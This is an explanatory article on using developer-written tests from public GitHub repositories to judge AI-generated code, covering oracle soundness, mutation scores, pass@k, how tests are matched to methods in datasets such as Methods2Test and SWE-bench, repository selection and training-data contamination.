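# Human-written tests from public repositories as a standard for judging AI-generated code, and the risk that models have already seen them

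## What does it mean to judge a model's code with tests people wrote?

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, can write computer programs from a description in plain English. To compare them, researchers use benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with an agreed way of scoring the answers. Many benchmarks for code come from GitHub, a website where software projects keep their source code in public. Each project has a repository, which holds its files and the history of every change to them. Many repositories also hold tests that the project's developers wrote to check their program. A mined benchmark is one whose tasks researchers extract from existing repositories instead of writing them for the evaluation. The model writes the code for a piece of work from a project's past, and the answer counts as correct if it passes all the developers' tests.

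### One function and its test

An automated test, as Bender explains in *Testing Overview*, a guide to testing at Google, is a small piece of code that calls into a larger system, usually with a known input, and verifies the result. A unit test is an automated test of narrow scope, typically for a single class or method. Here is one in Python, below the function it checks:

```python
def is_leap(year):
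    return year % 4 == 0 and (year % 100 != 0 or year % 400 == 0)

def test_is_leap():
    assert is_leap(2024)
    assert not is_leap(2023)
```

The function `is_leap` returns true for leap years, which are years divisible by 4, except for century years not divisible by 400. Each line that begins with `assert` is an assertion, a condition that must hold for the test to pass. `is_leap` is the focal method, the method or function the test is meant to check. A project's automated tests together form its test suite.

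Suppose researchers remove `is_leap` and ask models for "a helper that tells whether a year is a leap year". One model answers with `return year % 4 == 0`. This gives the right result for 2024 and 2023, so the test passes, but the code is wrong because it makes 1900 a leap year. Wrong code that passes all the tests is called a false accept. A second model writes the full rule correctly but names its function `leap_year`. The test calls `is_leap`, which does not exist, so the test fails. This is a false reject, meaning correct code that fails at least one test. The request did not specify a name, and the code failed only because its function name differed from the developer's.

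Software testers use the word oracle for whatever decides whether a program's output is correct. In a mined benchmark, the oracle is the assertions in the tests. In *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, Barr, Harman and colleagues compare real oracles with an imaginary one, the "ground truth", which is always right. An oracle is sound if everything it accepts is correct, and complete if it accepts everything that is correct, so a false accept is a failure of soundness and a false reject is a failure of completeness. Barr and colleagues add that oracles cannot in general be both, and that nobody can know the ground truth except in trivial cases. Theuncertainty about ground truth makes a benchmark's errors hard to count, because counting them requires a better judge than the tests.

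One problem is that a test checks only a small part of what a program does. *The Oracle Problem and the Teaching of Software Testing* gives the example of a program that adds 2 and 2 and returns 4 after ten hours. A test that compares only the answer will pass. A developer could add a time limit, but the program's effects on memory, the hard disk and the printer would still be unchecked, and no developer writes checks for everything.

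A single test can also pass broken code and fail working code. Google's guide to unit testing describes a test that checks whether creating a user triggers a particular call to the database. If a bug deletes the record a moment later, the test still passes. If an engineer rewrites the code to store the same record through a slightly different call, the test fails even though the code still works. Google's engineers call a test brittle when it breaks on a harmless change, and they advise checking that the user exists afterwards, regardless of how the record was stored. Inside a project, a developer may spend an afternoon fixing a brittle test. In a benchmark, models can't fix the test, so a model loses the point if it solves the problem in a way the test doesn't allow.

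### Tests before and after a change

Many mined tasks ask for a change to an existing program. On GitHub, a user reports a bug or requests a feature in an issue, a developer responds with a pull request (a proposed set of changes), and the project's maintainers merge it if they approve. The merged code becomes the benchmark's known correct answer, called the reference solution or gold patch. The researchers then take a snapshot of the repository from just before the merge and run the tests on it with and without the reference solution.

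A fail-to-pass test fails on the old code and passes once the reference solution is applied. A pass-to-pass test passes both times, so it checks that a change hasn't broken behaviour it should leave alone. In SWE-bench, the best-known benchmark of this kind, a model is given the issue and the code but not the tests. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) explains that the model's change must pass both groups of tests to count as a success.

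If `is_leap` were a new function, `test_is_leap` would be a fail-to-pass test, but it would fail on the old code only because the function did not exist yet. *SWE-Factory* (2025), which describes an automatic pipeline for building such benchmarks, calls this "error2pass" and treats these tasks as unsuitable because they can make models look weaker than they are. The second model's `leap_year` is the kind of answer that would be underrated. However, excluding these tasks also excludes some ordinary programming work, since programmers are asked to write functions that do not exist yet.

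### How much do the tests check?

Coverage is the share of a program's statements or branches that the tests execute. Developers like it because it is easy to compute, but it is a weak guide to whether the tests would catch a mistake. `test_is_leap` runs the only statement in `is_leap`, so coverage is 100%, but the test did not catch the wrong answer. Bender points out that coverage records that a line ran, not what happened as a result. *Practical Mutation Testing at Scale* (Petrović and Ivanković, 2021) gives a case where the tests execute a line that appends text to a buffer but never check the buffer.

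Mutation score is a stricter measure. A tool inserts small deliberate faults into the code, one at a time, and reruns the tests on each faulty copy, or mutant. The score is the share of these faults that the tests detect. Take four mutants of `is_leap`:

| Fault | Result of `test_is_leap` |
|---|---|
| `and` becomes `or` | fails on 2023: detected |
| `year % 4 == 0` becomes `year % 4 != 0` | fails on 2024: detected |
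| `year % 400 == 0` becomes `year % 400 != 0` | passes: missed |
| everything after `and` disappears | passes: missed |

The tests catch 2 of the 4 mutants, a mutation score of 50%. The last mutant is the same as the first model's wrong answer. One more assertion, `assert not is_leap(1900)`, would catch both missed faults.

Artificial faults, or mutants, are only worth counting if they behave like real ones. In *Does mutation testing improve testing practices?*, Petrović, Ivanković and colleagues (2021) examined almost 15 million mutants from Google's projects, together with past fixes of serious bugs. They found evidence that mutation testing on the change that introduced a bug would have revealed a gap in the tests, and that the tests later added with the fix would have closed it. Running a large test suite on every possible mutant would take too much computing time at Google's scale, so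 the company's system mutates only changed lines that tests already cover, and makes one mutant per line.

### From test results to a score

The usual measure is the pass rate, the share of tasks for which the model's code passes every test. A more lenient measure is the average share of tests passed. *Measuring Coding Challenge Competence With APPS* (2021), which introduced a large set of programming-contest problems, reported both. The average was useful for comparing models when they solved almost no tasks, but it gives partial credit to programs that fail only on rare inputs, which are still broken. SWE-bench and most related benchmarks use the pass rate.

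Models add a complication, in that the same model can write different code each time it gets the same task. The standard way to handle this is pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts passes. One could simply generate k attempts per task and look, but the result swings a good deal from run to run. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, instead generate a larger number n of attempts, count the number c that pass, and compute

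$$\text{pass@}k = \mathbb{E}_{\text{problems}}\left[1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}\right]$$

The fraction is the number of ways to choose k attempts that all fail, divided by the number of ways to choose any k attempts. This gives the probability that k attempts chosen at random all fail, so one minus the fraction is the probability that at least one succeeds. The symbol in front of the bracket means an average over all the problems.

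Suppose a model makes 10 attempts at a problem and 3 pass. For k = 5, there are 21 ways to choose five attempts from the seven failures and 252 ways to choose five from all ten, so pass@5 is 1 − 21/252, or about 0.92. For k = 1, the formula reduces to c/n, which is 0.3 here. Chen and colleagues show that estimating pass@5 directly from that 0.3, as 1 − 0.7⁵ or about 0.83, is biased.

Pass@k for large k should be read with care, because a passing attempt is useful only if somebody can recognise it. Codex-S, a model trained by Chen and colleagues, produced at least one passing answer in 100 attempts on 77.5% of their problems. The figure was 44.5% when they picked a single attempt without running the tests, choosing the one to which the model gave the highest average probability. A programmer who has no tests yet also has to choose without them. Pass@1 avoids this problem and is still the main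 measure in recent work such as *CodeForge-MA* (2026).

### Why researchers run the code

Before about 2021, researchers mostly judged a model's code by comparing its text with a reference solution, without running it. They usually used BLEU, a score from machine translation that counts how many short sequences of words the two texts share and penalises answers that are too short. *Out of the BLEU* (Evtikhiev and Sokolov, 2022) lists thirteen papers and projects on code generation from 2016 to 2022, ten of which used BLEU.

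In the leap-year example, the faulty `return year % 4 == 0` copies the opening of the reference solution word for word. A correct answer could be `return calendar.monthrange(year, 2)[1] == 29`, which uses Python's calendar library to check whether February has 29 days and shares almost no text with the reference. Any measure of similarity to the reference will tend to score the faulty version higher, because most tasks have endlessly many correct programs and the reference solution is just one of them.

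The measurements agree with the example. Chen and colleagues plotted the BLEU scores of correct and incorrect answers to the same problem, and the two distributions overlapped heavily. *CodeBERTScore* (2023) reports rank correlations between BLEU and passing the tests of 0.11 to 0.48 across four programming languages, where 1 would mean perfect agreement. *User Centric Evaluation of Code Generation Tools* (2024) quotes a comparison in which BLEU rose on harder problems, although models did worse on them. Evtikhiev and Sokolov had developers grade answers to short Python questions. On all six similarity measures they used, a gap of less than five points out of 100 between two models' scores was too small to say reliably which model people would prefer. Papers at the time were claiming progress on smaller gaps.

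Text comparison still has a supporting role. *CodeForge-MA* uses CodeBLEU, which also compares the structure of the code, to check whether training is going smoothly, but never to choose between models.

Evtikhiev and Sokolov did not expect running the code to replace the older measures altogether. They reasonably objected that someone would have to write a separate, careful set of tests for every kind of task.

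### From hand-written problems to real projects

At first, researchers wrote the tests themselves. Chen and colleagues released HumanEval alongside their model Codex. It has 164 small Python problems with an average of 7.7 tests each, all written by hand. Codex solved 28.8% of the problems with one attempt at each. *From Code Foundation Models to Agents and Applications* (2025), a survey of the field, reports success rates above 95%, so HumanEval is no longer a useful measure.

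Its problems were also very different from a programmer's daily work. Most can be solved with a few self-contained lines of code. In *SWE-bench*, Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) argued that fixing a real bug can mean searching a large repository and understanding how functions in different files interact. The projects in their benchmark average 438,000 lines of code, and the best model in their first tests resolved 1.96% of the issues. Developers' tests are also realistic because projects already use them to decide whether to accept new code.

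People have been writing tests for decades, so there are also more of them than any benchmark team could commission. Methods2Test, a dataset by Tufano, Deng and colleagues (2022), pairs 780,944 tests from 91,385 Java projects with the methods they test.

The third attraction is cost, though the case for it is more mixed. The tests are free, but getting old projects to run takes work. *CodeBenchGen* (2024) reported that benchmarks from repositories still needed people to set up the software, debug it and find the right commands, which limited how far the benchmarks could grow. A year later, *SWE-Factory* used language models to do much of that work. It produced 269 valid tasks from 671 issues at an average of about 4.5 US cents each, so money is no longer much of an obstacle, although the other 402 issues yielded nothing usable. Cheap construction has led to many more benchmarks. *BenchMeUp*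 (2026) counts hundreds in software engineering, and according to *Knowledge-Centric Automated Issue Resolution* (2026), the descendants of SWE-bench now cover other programming languages, issues with images and requests for new features.

### What the model may have seen

Training adjusts a language model to predict what comes next in a very large body of text and code, called its training data. The training cut-off is the date when collection of that data ended. For Codex, OpenAI gathered Python files from 54 million public GitHub repositories in May 2020, so the files could not include a function that first appeared on GitHub that June. Contamination is the presence of benchmark tasks, solutions or tests in a model's training data. Chen and colleagues wrote HumanEval by hand to avoid contamination, because their model had trained on a large fraction of GitHub, where more than ten public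 repositories contained solutions to problems from a single contest website.

Benchmarks mined from public repositories take their problems from the source that HumanEval avoided. Jimenez and colleagues recognized that models might have already seen such problems and proposed using issues from after a model's training cut-off, which works until the next model trains on newer data. In 2024, OpenAI considered models trained on internet text likely to be contaminated on SWE-bench.

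A reference standard for code must therefore give correct verdicts, and the model must not have seen the answers.

A plausible pass rate doesn't prove that the tests judged each answer correctly, because errors can cancel. Suppose 60 of 100 answers are correct. If the tests reject 6 of those and accept 6 of the 40 wrong ones, the pass rate is still the correct 60%, but 12 of the verdicts are wrong. Anyone who uses the individual verdicts, for example to study which kinds of bug a model can fix, will be working with all 12 errors.

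The second condition can fail even when the tests judge every piece of code correctly. If a model reproduces the merged fix from memory, its code is correct and should pass the tests, but its score will overstate how well it would do on a bug that nobody has fixed yet.

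## How is a piece of code matched to the tests that check it?

Most projects keep no record of which test checks which method. Their developers can usually tell from memory or from the names, but researchers using thousands of projects have to work out the links automatically. If a link is wrong, a model's code is judged by a test that doesn't check it, and the result can be wrong.

### The rules of Methods2Test

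Methods2Test, the Java dataset by Tufano, Deng and colleagues, matches tests to code using names and the calls each test makes. Java groups methods into classes, and the label `@Test` marks the method after it as a test for JUnit, a widely used Java testing tool, to run. Here is an invented Java program for a shop, with its tests.

```java
// src/main/java/shop/Basket.java
class Basket {
    int pence = 0;
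    void add(int price)        { pence += price; }
    void discount(int percent) { pence -= pence * percent / 100; }
    void clear()               { pence = 0; }
    int total()                { return pence; }
}

// src/test/java/shop/BasketTest.java
class BasketTest {
    Basket basket = new Basket();

    @Test void newBasketIsFree() {
        assertEquals(0, basket.total());
    }
    @Test void tenPercentOff() {
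        basket.add(200);
        basket.discount(10);
        assertEquals(180, basket.total());
    }
    @Test void formatsPrices() {
        basket.clear();
        assertEquals("£1.80", Money.format(180));
    }
}
```

Tufano and colleagues first parse each project, which turns its text into a structured list of classes, methods and calls. The test `newBasketIsFree` then goes through these steps:

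1. `BasketTest` contains a method marked `@Test`, so it counts as a test class.
2. Java developers usually keep tests in folders that mirror those of the program. The path rule swaps `src/test` for `src/main` and looks in `src/main/java/shop`.
3. The class-name rule removes "Test" from the start or end of `BasketTest` and finds `Basket` in that folder. `Basket` is now the focal class.
4. The method-name rule removes any "test" from the start or end of the test's own name and looks for a method of that name in `Basket`. A test named `testTotal` would match `total` at this point. `Basket` has no method called `newBasketIsFree`, so the search continues.
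5. The unique-call rule lists the methods that the test calls and keeps those that `Basket` defines. Only `total` is left, so `total` becomes the focal method.

The rules discard `tenPercentOff`. Its name matches no method, and it calls three methods of `Basket`, so the unique-call rule can't match it to one. This removes the only test in the file that checks the discount. If the developer had named it `testDiscount`, the method-name rule would have kept it.

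The rules also link `formatsPrices` to the wrong method. The test checks `Money.format`, but the only `Basket` method it calls is `clear`, which the developer added for cleanup, so the unique-call rule links the test to `clear`. If a benchmark then deletes `clear` and asks a model to write it, a version with an empty body passes the test.

### How many links are wrong?

The rules produced 887,646 pairs of a test and a method, and 780,944 remained after Tufano and colleagues removed duplicates. They split these into a training set of 624,022 pairs, a validation set of 78,534 and a test set of 78,388, and kept all pairs from each repository in the same set. Otherwise a model could be trained on one method and evaluated on a near-copy from the same project.

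To check the links, two of the researchers independently inspected 97 pairs from the training set and then discussed their disagreements. They judged 90.72% of the links correct, which is 88 of 97. A sample this small leaves a good deal of uncertainty. The Wilson interval, a standard formula for the uncertainty of a proportion, gives the range

$$\frac{\hat p + \frac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \frac{z^2}{n}}$$

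where p̂ is the observed share (88/97), n is the sample size (97) and z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. The result is 83% to 95%. If 9 in 97 links are wrong across the whole dataset, that makes about 72,500 wrong links, and the interval allows anything from about 39,000 to 130,000. Wrong links on this scale are tolerable in training data, but they would be a serious problem in a benchmark whose models differ by a few points.

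The pairs also come from fewer repositories than the paper's table suggests. In the dataset's documentation, Tufano and colleagues explain that they analysed the 91,385 repositories listed in the table, but that the pairs come from only 9,410 of them. Later work such as *Less is More* (2025), a study of noise in datasets of this kind, repeats the larger figure. In *AsserT5*, Primbs, Fein and Fraser (2025) also reached a total of 9,410 when they went back to the original projects, of which they could still copy 9,184 but not the other 226.

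The average project therefore supplies 83 pairs, rather than the 9 implied by the larger count, and the test set draws on 1,017 projects rather than 10,093. A project's tests come from the same developers and reflect their habits, so 83 pairs from one project are weaker evidence about a model than 83 pairs from different projects.

### Nobody ran the tests

Tufano and colleagues didn't build the projects or run any tests, so the dataset doesn't record whether a test passes even on its own focal method. They list both steps as future work, along with measuring coverage. They wanted to train models to write tests, and a model can learn from the text of a test that no longer runs.

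Before using these pairs to judge code, evaluators must build each project and confirm that the test passes on the original method. They should also break the method and confirm that the test then fails. The result can depend on how they break it. If they replace the body of `clear` with a command that stops the program, `formatsPrices` fails, but this shows only that the test calls `clear`. If they leave the body empty instead, the test still passes, which shows that it was matched to the wrong method.

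Building old projects takes the most work. Rao, Jain and colleagues (2023), in *CAT-LM Training Language Models on Aligned Code And Tests*, needed working projects to evaluate a model that writes tests, but could build only 54 of 97 Java projects and 41 of 152 Python projects.

Once a project runs, a benchmark has little reason to use only the paired test. It can use the pairs to find methods that have at least one test, then run the project's whole test suite on the model's answer. The suite would include `tenPercentOff` and any other test the rules discarded.

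### Looser names in Python

Methods2Test relies heavily on Java's conventions to match tests to code. Python has fewer such conventions, and a Python function need not belong to a class. *pyMethods2Test* (Abdelmadjid and Dyer, 2025) adapted the approach to 88,846 Python projects that use pytest or unittest, two common testing tools.

Abdelmadjid and Dyer first look for the focal file, the one containing the code under test. If a test file imports only one other file from the project, they choose that one. Otherwise they compare file names, so that `test_foo.py` leads to `foo.py`. Within the test, they collect the calls to the project's own functions and check whether the test's name ends with the name of one of them. For example, they link `test_is_leap` to `is_leap`. If no name fits exactly, they take the most similar one, as long as its similarity score is at least 50, a cutoff they chose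 after looking at examples. Their slides show a test named `test_fact` that belongs to a function named `factorial`.

Abdelmadjid and Dyer found 22,662,037 tests and linked 2,198,378 of them, or just under 10%. One reason for the low share is that they have no equivalent of the unique-call rule. A test named `test_century_years` that calls only `is_leap` would probably get no link because the names are so different, whereas the Java rules would link it. Their dataset is larger than Methods2Test, but they give no accuracy figure and acknowledge that some links may be wrong, particularly in projects with unusual names.

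### Links made by hand

To measure how well an automatic rule matches tests to code, researchers need people to read tests and decide what each one checks. TestRoutes, which Kicsi, Vidács and Gyimóthy published in 2020, is a hand-labelled collection of 220 Java tests. It is large enough for checking a rule but far too small for training a model.

Hand labels have errors too. White and Krinke (2022), in *TCTracer*, examined existing hand-made links for seven projects and kept only the TestRoutes links for Gson, a Java library. They rejected the other six projects for reasons that included a lack of random sampling, tests that were too similar to one another, and mistakes. For three more projects, three judges independently labelled randomly chosen tests, then discussed each disagreement until they all agreed. This gave 218 links in total.

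White and Krinke used them to measure precision, the share of a rule's links that are correct, and recall, the share of the correct links that the rule finds. The averages over the four projects were:

| Rule | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Names of test and method match exactly, and so do their classes | 93% | 9% |
| Test's name contains the method's name, and likewise for the classes | 37% | 32% |
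| Test's name contains the name of a method that it ran | 91% | 35% |
| Method is the last to return before an assertion | 63% | 62% |

The exact-match rule is close to Methods2Test's path, class-name and method-name rules combined. Its 93% precision is consistent with the 90.72% from the hand check, but it misses about nine in ten correct links. The unique-call rule must recover some of these, though Tufano and colleagues did not measure how many. White and Krinke give an example from the Commons Collections library, where two tests check the method `disjunction`. An exact match misses one of them because it is named `testDisjunctionAsUnionMinusIntersection`.

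The last-call rule finds far more links but often picks the wrong method. In `tenPercentOff`, the last call before the assertion is `total`, which only reads the result of the discount. Because of such errors, Primbs and colleagues preferred Methods2Test to datasets built with this simpler rule.

All these rules work poorly on tests that check several methods at once. White and Krinke's judges found that the typical test had one focal method, but the average was 1.66 and one Gson test had 12. A dataset that allows only one focal method per test can't record every match for tests like these.

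Language models can help with the matching. *Large Language Models for Unit Testing* (2025), a review, describes TestLinker, which uses a trained model to predict the focal method's name and then applies rules to find the actual method. The review calls the area under-explored.

### Pairs of whole files

Pairing files instead of methods avoids much of this difficulty, because developers name test files and test classes far more consistently than single tests. When White and Krinke applied the exact-name rule to classes, every link it made was correct, and it found 81% of all correct links.

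Rao and colleagues paired code files with test files to train CAT-LM. For a code file named `Basket`, they searched for `BasketTest`, `TestBasket`, `test_Basket` or `Basket_test`. If none existed, they accepted the test file with the most similar name, as long as its similarity score was above 0.85. This gave 1,156,763 pairs from about 197,000 Java and Python projects, but well over half of the roughly three million test files stayed unpaired.

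Pairing is even easier in Go, because the tests for `election.go` normally sit in `election_test.go`. Piplani, Raj and colleagues (2025), in *Go-UT-Bench*, collected 5,264 pairs this way from ten projects, including 1,935 from Kubernetes. They did not run the tests either. They used the pairs to train models to write tests, and another language model judged which of two outputs was closer to the developers' version.

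A file pair keeps every test in the file, including `tenPercentOff`, but if a model rewrites `Basket.java` and one test fails, the pair doesn't identify the method at fault. It also doesn't show whether any test in the file checks a given method, which matters when each task in a benchmark is to write a single method.

### Links from running the tests

Researchers can also match code to tests without relying on names by recording coverage separately for each test. In *Domain Adaptation for Code Model-based Unit Test Case Generation*, Shin, Hemmati and colleagues (2023) built a database of these records for five Java projects and used it to map each line of code to the tests that run it.

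These links record what happened when the tests ran, but a test runs much more code than it checks. `tenPercentOff` runs `add`, `discount` and `total`, and `formatsPrices` still has a link to `clear`. White and Krinke tried several ways to narrow the list. One of them adapts Tarantula, a method for locating bugs, and gives a high score to methods that few other tests run. If test t runs method f, the score is

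$$\text{score}(t,f) = \frac{1}{\frac{n_f - 1}{N - 1} + 1}$$

where n_f is the number of tests that run f and N is the number of tests in the suite. `BasketTest` has three tests, and two of them run `total`, so for `tenPercentOff` the score of `total` is 1/(1/2 + 1), or about 0.67. Only `tenPercentOff` runs `add` and `discount`, so both score 1. The formula correctly rules out `total` but cannot separate the other two. In a larger suite, more tests would put something in the basket first, and the score of `add` would fall. Across the four projects, this method reached 59% precision and 75% recall.

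Low precision does less harm when judging code than when training a model. If a benchmark runs ten tests on a model's `discount` and only two of them check it, the other eight use computing time but rarely change the verdict. If the benchmark misses one of those two, wrong code may pass. Coverage therefore suits benchmarks well if the projects can be run. White and Krinke considered building and running a thousand GitHub projects prohibitively slow, which is why the large datasets match tests to code by name.

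### Following the developer's change

SWE-bench uses pull requests to match code to tests, so it doesn't need to search for a focal method. When developers fix a bug, they often add a test for it in the same pull request, which links the test to the code. Jimenez and colleagues collected 93,139 pull requests from 12 popular Python projects and turned them into tasks as follows.

They kept a pull request if the maintainers had merged it, it resolved an issue and it changed a test file. They found the issues by searching the title, description and commit messages for phrases such as "fixes #24", and recognised test files by words such as "test" in the file's path. These filters left 11,407 candidates.

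Next, the edits to test files in each change became the test patch, and all other edits became the reference solution. The issue text given to the model can include comments posted before the developer's first commit, but not later ones, because those might give away the fix.

Then they applied the test patch and ran every test in the files it touched, with and without the reference solution. They kept a candidate only if everything installed and ran and at least one test was fail-to-pass. They also dropped any candidate whose tests failed on the old code with errors typical of a missing name, because such tests would reject answers like `leap_year`. This left 2,294 tasks, about 2.5% of the pull requests.

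Suppose `discount` used to subtract the percentage as if it were pence, so 10% off 200 gave 190. A developer corrects it and adds `tenPercentOff` in the same pull request. SWE-bench's method, applied to Java, would make `tenPercentOff` the fail-to-pass test, although Methods2Test discards it. The other two tests in the file would become pass-to-pass, and it would no longer matter that `formatsPrices` has little to do with baskets.

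Unlike the links in Methods2Test, this kind of link is backed by evidence that the test failed on the old code and passed on the corrected code. But this approach excludes most code, because a method can enter the benchmark only if someone reported a problem with it, fixed it and changed the tests in the same pull request.

The remaining tests can also check too little. Every task has at least one fail-to-pass test, but only 40% have two or more, so most tasks rely on a single test to check whether the model has solved the reported problem. The median task has another 51 tests for existing behaviour, all from the files that the developer edited. If a model's new `discount` breaks the checkout page, but the tests for that page are in a file the developer didn't edit, those tests never run.

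Running the tests once is not enough to confirm a match. *SWT-Bench* (2024), a benchmark for writing tests that reuses the SWE-bench data, leaves out 311 of the 2,294 tasks because the reference solution failed some of the tests or did not run without errors. A test that changes from fail to pass may also not match the issue, since developers sometimes include other work in the same pull request. According to *Coding Agents Don't Know When to Act* (2026), software engineers read the tasks for SWE-bench Verified and removed those with vague issues or overly restrictive tests.

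## Which repositories are chosen, and how is the dataset kept working?

GitHub hosts tens to hundreds of millions of projects, and most are unsuitable for a benchmark. Maj, Muroya and colleagues (2024) took large random samples for *The Fault in Our Stars* and found that the median Java project had 655 lines of code and seven days between its first and last recorded change. Kalliamvakou and colleagues (2014) had already warned in *The Promises and Perils of Mining GitHub* that most projects were personal and inactive, and that people also used the site for free storage and web hosting. Researchers therefore filter repositories before extracting tasks, which removes many unsuitable projects but also changes what kind of software the benchmark contains.

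### Licence, forks and recent activity

Tufano and colleagues kept only projects with an open-source licence, so that they could legally redistribute the code in Methods2Test. This filter does almost nothing to select for quality, though it probably removes some casual projects whose owners never thought about a licence.

A fork is a copy of a repository that GitHub records as such. Leaving out forks stops the same code from counting twice, but people also copy code without forking. Maj and colleagues cite earlier work in which up to 95% of the code files in some languages were copies of other files. *On the Impact of Programming Languages on Code Quality* (2019) re-examined a well-known study of GitHub projects and found 18 variants of Bitcoin in its sample.

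The activity filter is meant to ensure that someone still maintains the project. Methods2Test required an update within the previous five years. *What's Inside a GitHub Repository?* (2026) required at least one commit (a recorded change) in 2026, along with 100 commits in total, 100 stars and no forks. 116,013 repositories qualified. One commit is weak evidence of maintenance, since it may only correct a typo. The filter also removes small libraries that work well and no longer need changes.

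### What does a star show?

Any GitHub user can give a project a star with one click, and stars are easy to search by. Maj and colleagues found that 21 of 41 papers from three years of a conference on mining repositories used stars to choose projects, while only five sampled at random. *Adoption and Evolution of Code Style and Best Programming Practices* (2026) still describes stars as the best proxy for popularity "and, consequently, quality".

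*Curating GitHub for Engineered Software Projects* (Munaiah, Kroh and colleagues, 2017) tested several ways of recognising engineered projects, meaning those that follow sound software engineering practice, on 200 repositories whose status was already known. Accepting only projects with at least 10 stars gave 97% precision but missed about two thirds of the engineered projects (32% recall). The best classifier reached 82% precision and 86% recall.

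The choice between the star rule and the classifier depends on what the benchmark is for. The star rule suits a team that needs a few hundred sound projects, because only 3% of what it accepts is unsuitable, compared with 18% for the classifier. It is a problem for a team that wants to know how models perform on software in general, because the starred third is unlike the rest. In Maj and colleagues' samples, a 10-star minimum removed 98% of projects. The 1,000 most-starred Java projects had a median lifespan of 2,581 days, but many had been inactive for years and were still among the most-starred because projects rarely lose stars.

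People also give stars for reasons unrelated to the code. In their survey for *What's in a GitHub Star?*, Borges and Valente (2018) found that people most often gave stars to show appreciation or to bookmark a project for later. When Maj and colleagues inspected the smallest and least active of the top-starred projects, they found tutorials, interview questions and knitting patterns.

Choosing repositories by their stars can change a study's result. Maj and colleagues repeated a study that had found Java programmers were writing longer chains of method calls. Among top-starred projects, the share with chains of eight calls rose by 13% over the period studied. In three random samples, the share changed by −2%, 0.6% and 0.7%. A model's pass rate could also depend on which projects are chosen.

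### Getting the project to run

Tests are useful only if the project builds, with its libraries installed and its code compiled. Until recently, most projects failed at this step. The best method in *EnvBench* (2025) set up 29.47% of 665 projects in Java and related languages, and 6.69% of 329 Python projects. In *SWE-rebench*, Badertdinov, Golubev and colleagues (2025) had a language model read each Python project's files and write up to three installation recipes. This produced a working recipe for at least one task in 31% of repositories. *Automated Benchmark Generation for Repository-Level Coding Tasks* (2025) reports 20–30%. In *SWE-Compass* (2025), only about 2% of automatic builds worked at first, and repairs by 30 experts raised this to about 8%.

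Newer tools do much better. *RepoLaunch* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) built 78% of projects with an agent, a language model that runs commands, reads the errors and tries again. In *SWE-rebench V2* (2026), allowing ten set-up attempts instead of one nearly doubled the share of installed repositories in some settings. Whether a project counts as unbuildable therefore depends partly on how much computing time a team will spend on it.

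These rates aren't directly comparable, because the teams began with different projects and defined success differently. EnvBench checked Python projects for missing imports without running them. *Dependency Fabrication in Repository Deployment Agents* (2026) describes a later test in which 90% of repositories passed that check but only 38% passed when the dependencies were actually imported. RepoLaunch is stricter than EnvBench because it runs the tests, but it accepts a build if most of them pass.

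Li and colleagues used RepoLaunch to extend SWE-bench-Live, a benchmark in the style of SWE-bench that receives new tasks over time. They report how many candidates survived each step:

| Language | Issues collected | Description reliable | Project built | Test commands worked | Final tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Java | 1,200 | 508 | 396 | 372 | 160 |
| Go | 700 | 300 | 217 | 206 | 138 |
| JavaScript/TypeScript | 1,300 | 493 | 439 | 405 | 219 |
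| C/C++ | 2,200 | 997 | 822 | 710 | 253 |

Building is no longer the main obstacle for the Java candidates. Failed builds removed 112, while a language model rejected 692 for unreliable descriptions. The last step, which requires at least one fail-to-pass test, removed another 212. Only 13% of the Java issues became tasks.

The build filter favours software that is easy to run on its own. Programs that need a private server, a password or special hardware tend to drop out. A common build tool helps but doesn't guarantee a successful build. This help is one reason many studies use Java projects that build with Maven. Milanese, Salzano and colleagues (2026), in *Testing with Coding Agents*, chose Java for its standard build tools but could build only 95 of their 391 repositories.

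### Ten projects out of 9,410

The remaining filters concern the tests themselves. Cordeiro, Noei and Zou (2026), in *RefactorAssist*, wanted to know how often models break Java code when they refactor it, which means reorganising it without changing what it does. They started from the 9,410 repositories behind Methods2Test and narrowed them down in three steps:

1. They removed every repository whose name appeared in The Stack v2, the public training data of StarCoder2, one of the models they tested. This left 4,447.
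2. They kept repositories with at least 1,000 runnable tests. This left 17.
3. They removed repositories that came from the same author or organisation as another. This left 10.

They drew 1,000 pairs of a method and a passing test from each project. They ran each test class separately, with a limit of 600 seconds.

The 1,000-test minimum removed 99.6% of the repositories still under consideration when it was applied. It is meant to ensure that the tests detect when a model breaks something. But the count doesn't show how the tests are distributed, and a project can have 1,000 tests for one component and none for another. The minimum also selects large, heavily tested projects. Cordeiro and colleagues acknowledge that this may make models look better than they would on projects with fewer tests, and that their filters may favour simpler or better-documented code.

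Methods2Test had already excluded forks, but the last step still removed 7 of the 17 remaining repositories because they were too closely related to others. The final 10,000 pairs therefore come from only ten development teams.

Matching by name is also a rough way to exclude training data, because it misses renamed projects and code copied into repositories with different names. The check covers only StarCoder2, but Cordeiro and colleagues also tested GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet, whose makers don't fully disclose their training data.

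### 548 methods out of 4,624

In *Studying How Configurations Impact Code Generation in LLMs*, Donato, Mariani and colleagues (2025) tested how ChatGPT's settings affect the Java code it writes. They filtered both repositories and methods. They took the 910 Maven projects that had at least 500 stars and commits between October 2023 and June 2024, after the training cut-off of GPT-4o, the model they used.

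In these projects they looked for methods that developers had added during the same months. Each method needed at least five lines of code, at least five lines of Javadoc (a standard-format comment describing the method) and a matching test class. These criteria gave 4,624 methods, of which 653 had coverage of at least 80%. From those they picked 548 across a range of complexity, giving priority to the repositories with the most stars. Each method's Javadoc served as the request to the model.

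The coverage filter is there because a test can't find a mistake in a line that it never runs. Only 14% of candidates passed the filter, even though all were documented methods from popular projects and had a matching test class. Some of the other 86% may have dropped out because the project didn't build, since coverage can't be measured without running the tests. The methods that remained had average coverage of 97.4%, but as the leap-year example showed, tests with full coverage can still miss a wrong answer. Donato and colleagues therefore call code that passes the tests "plausible" rather than "correct".

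Researchers can add tests to poorly tested projects instead of dropping them. In *PolyCodeEval*, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) selected 58 projects in five languages, of which only 27 had line coverage above 85%. The Java projects averaged 31.3%. The team had Claude Sonnet 4.6 write tests for the uncovered parts, which brought all 58 above 85%.

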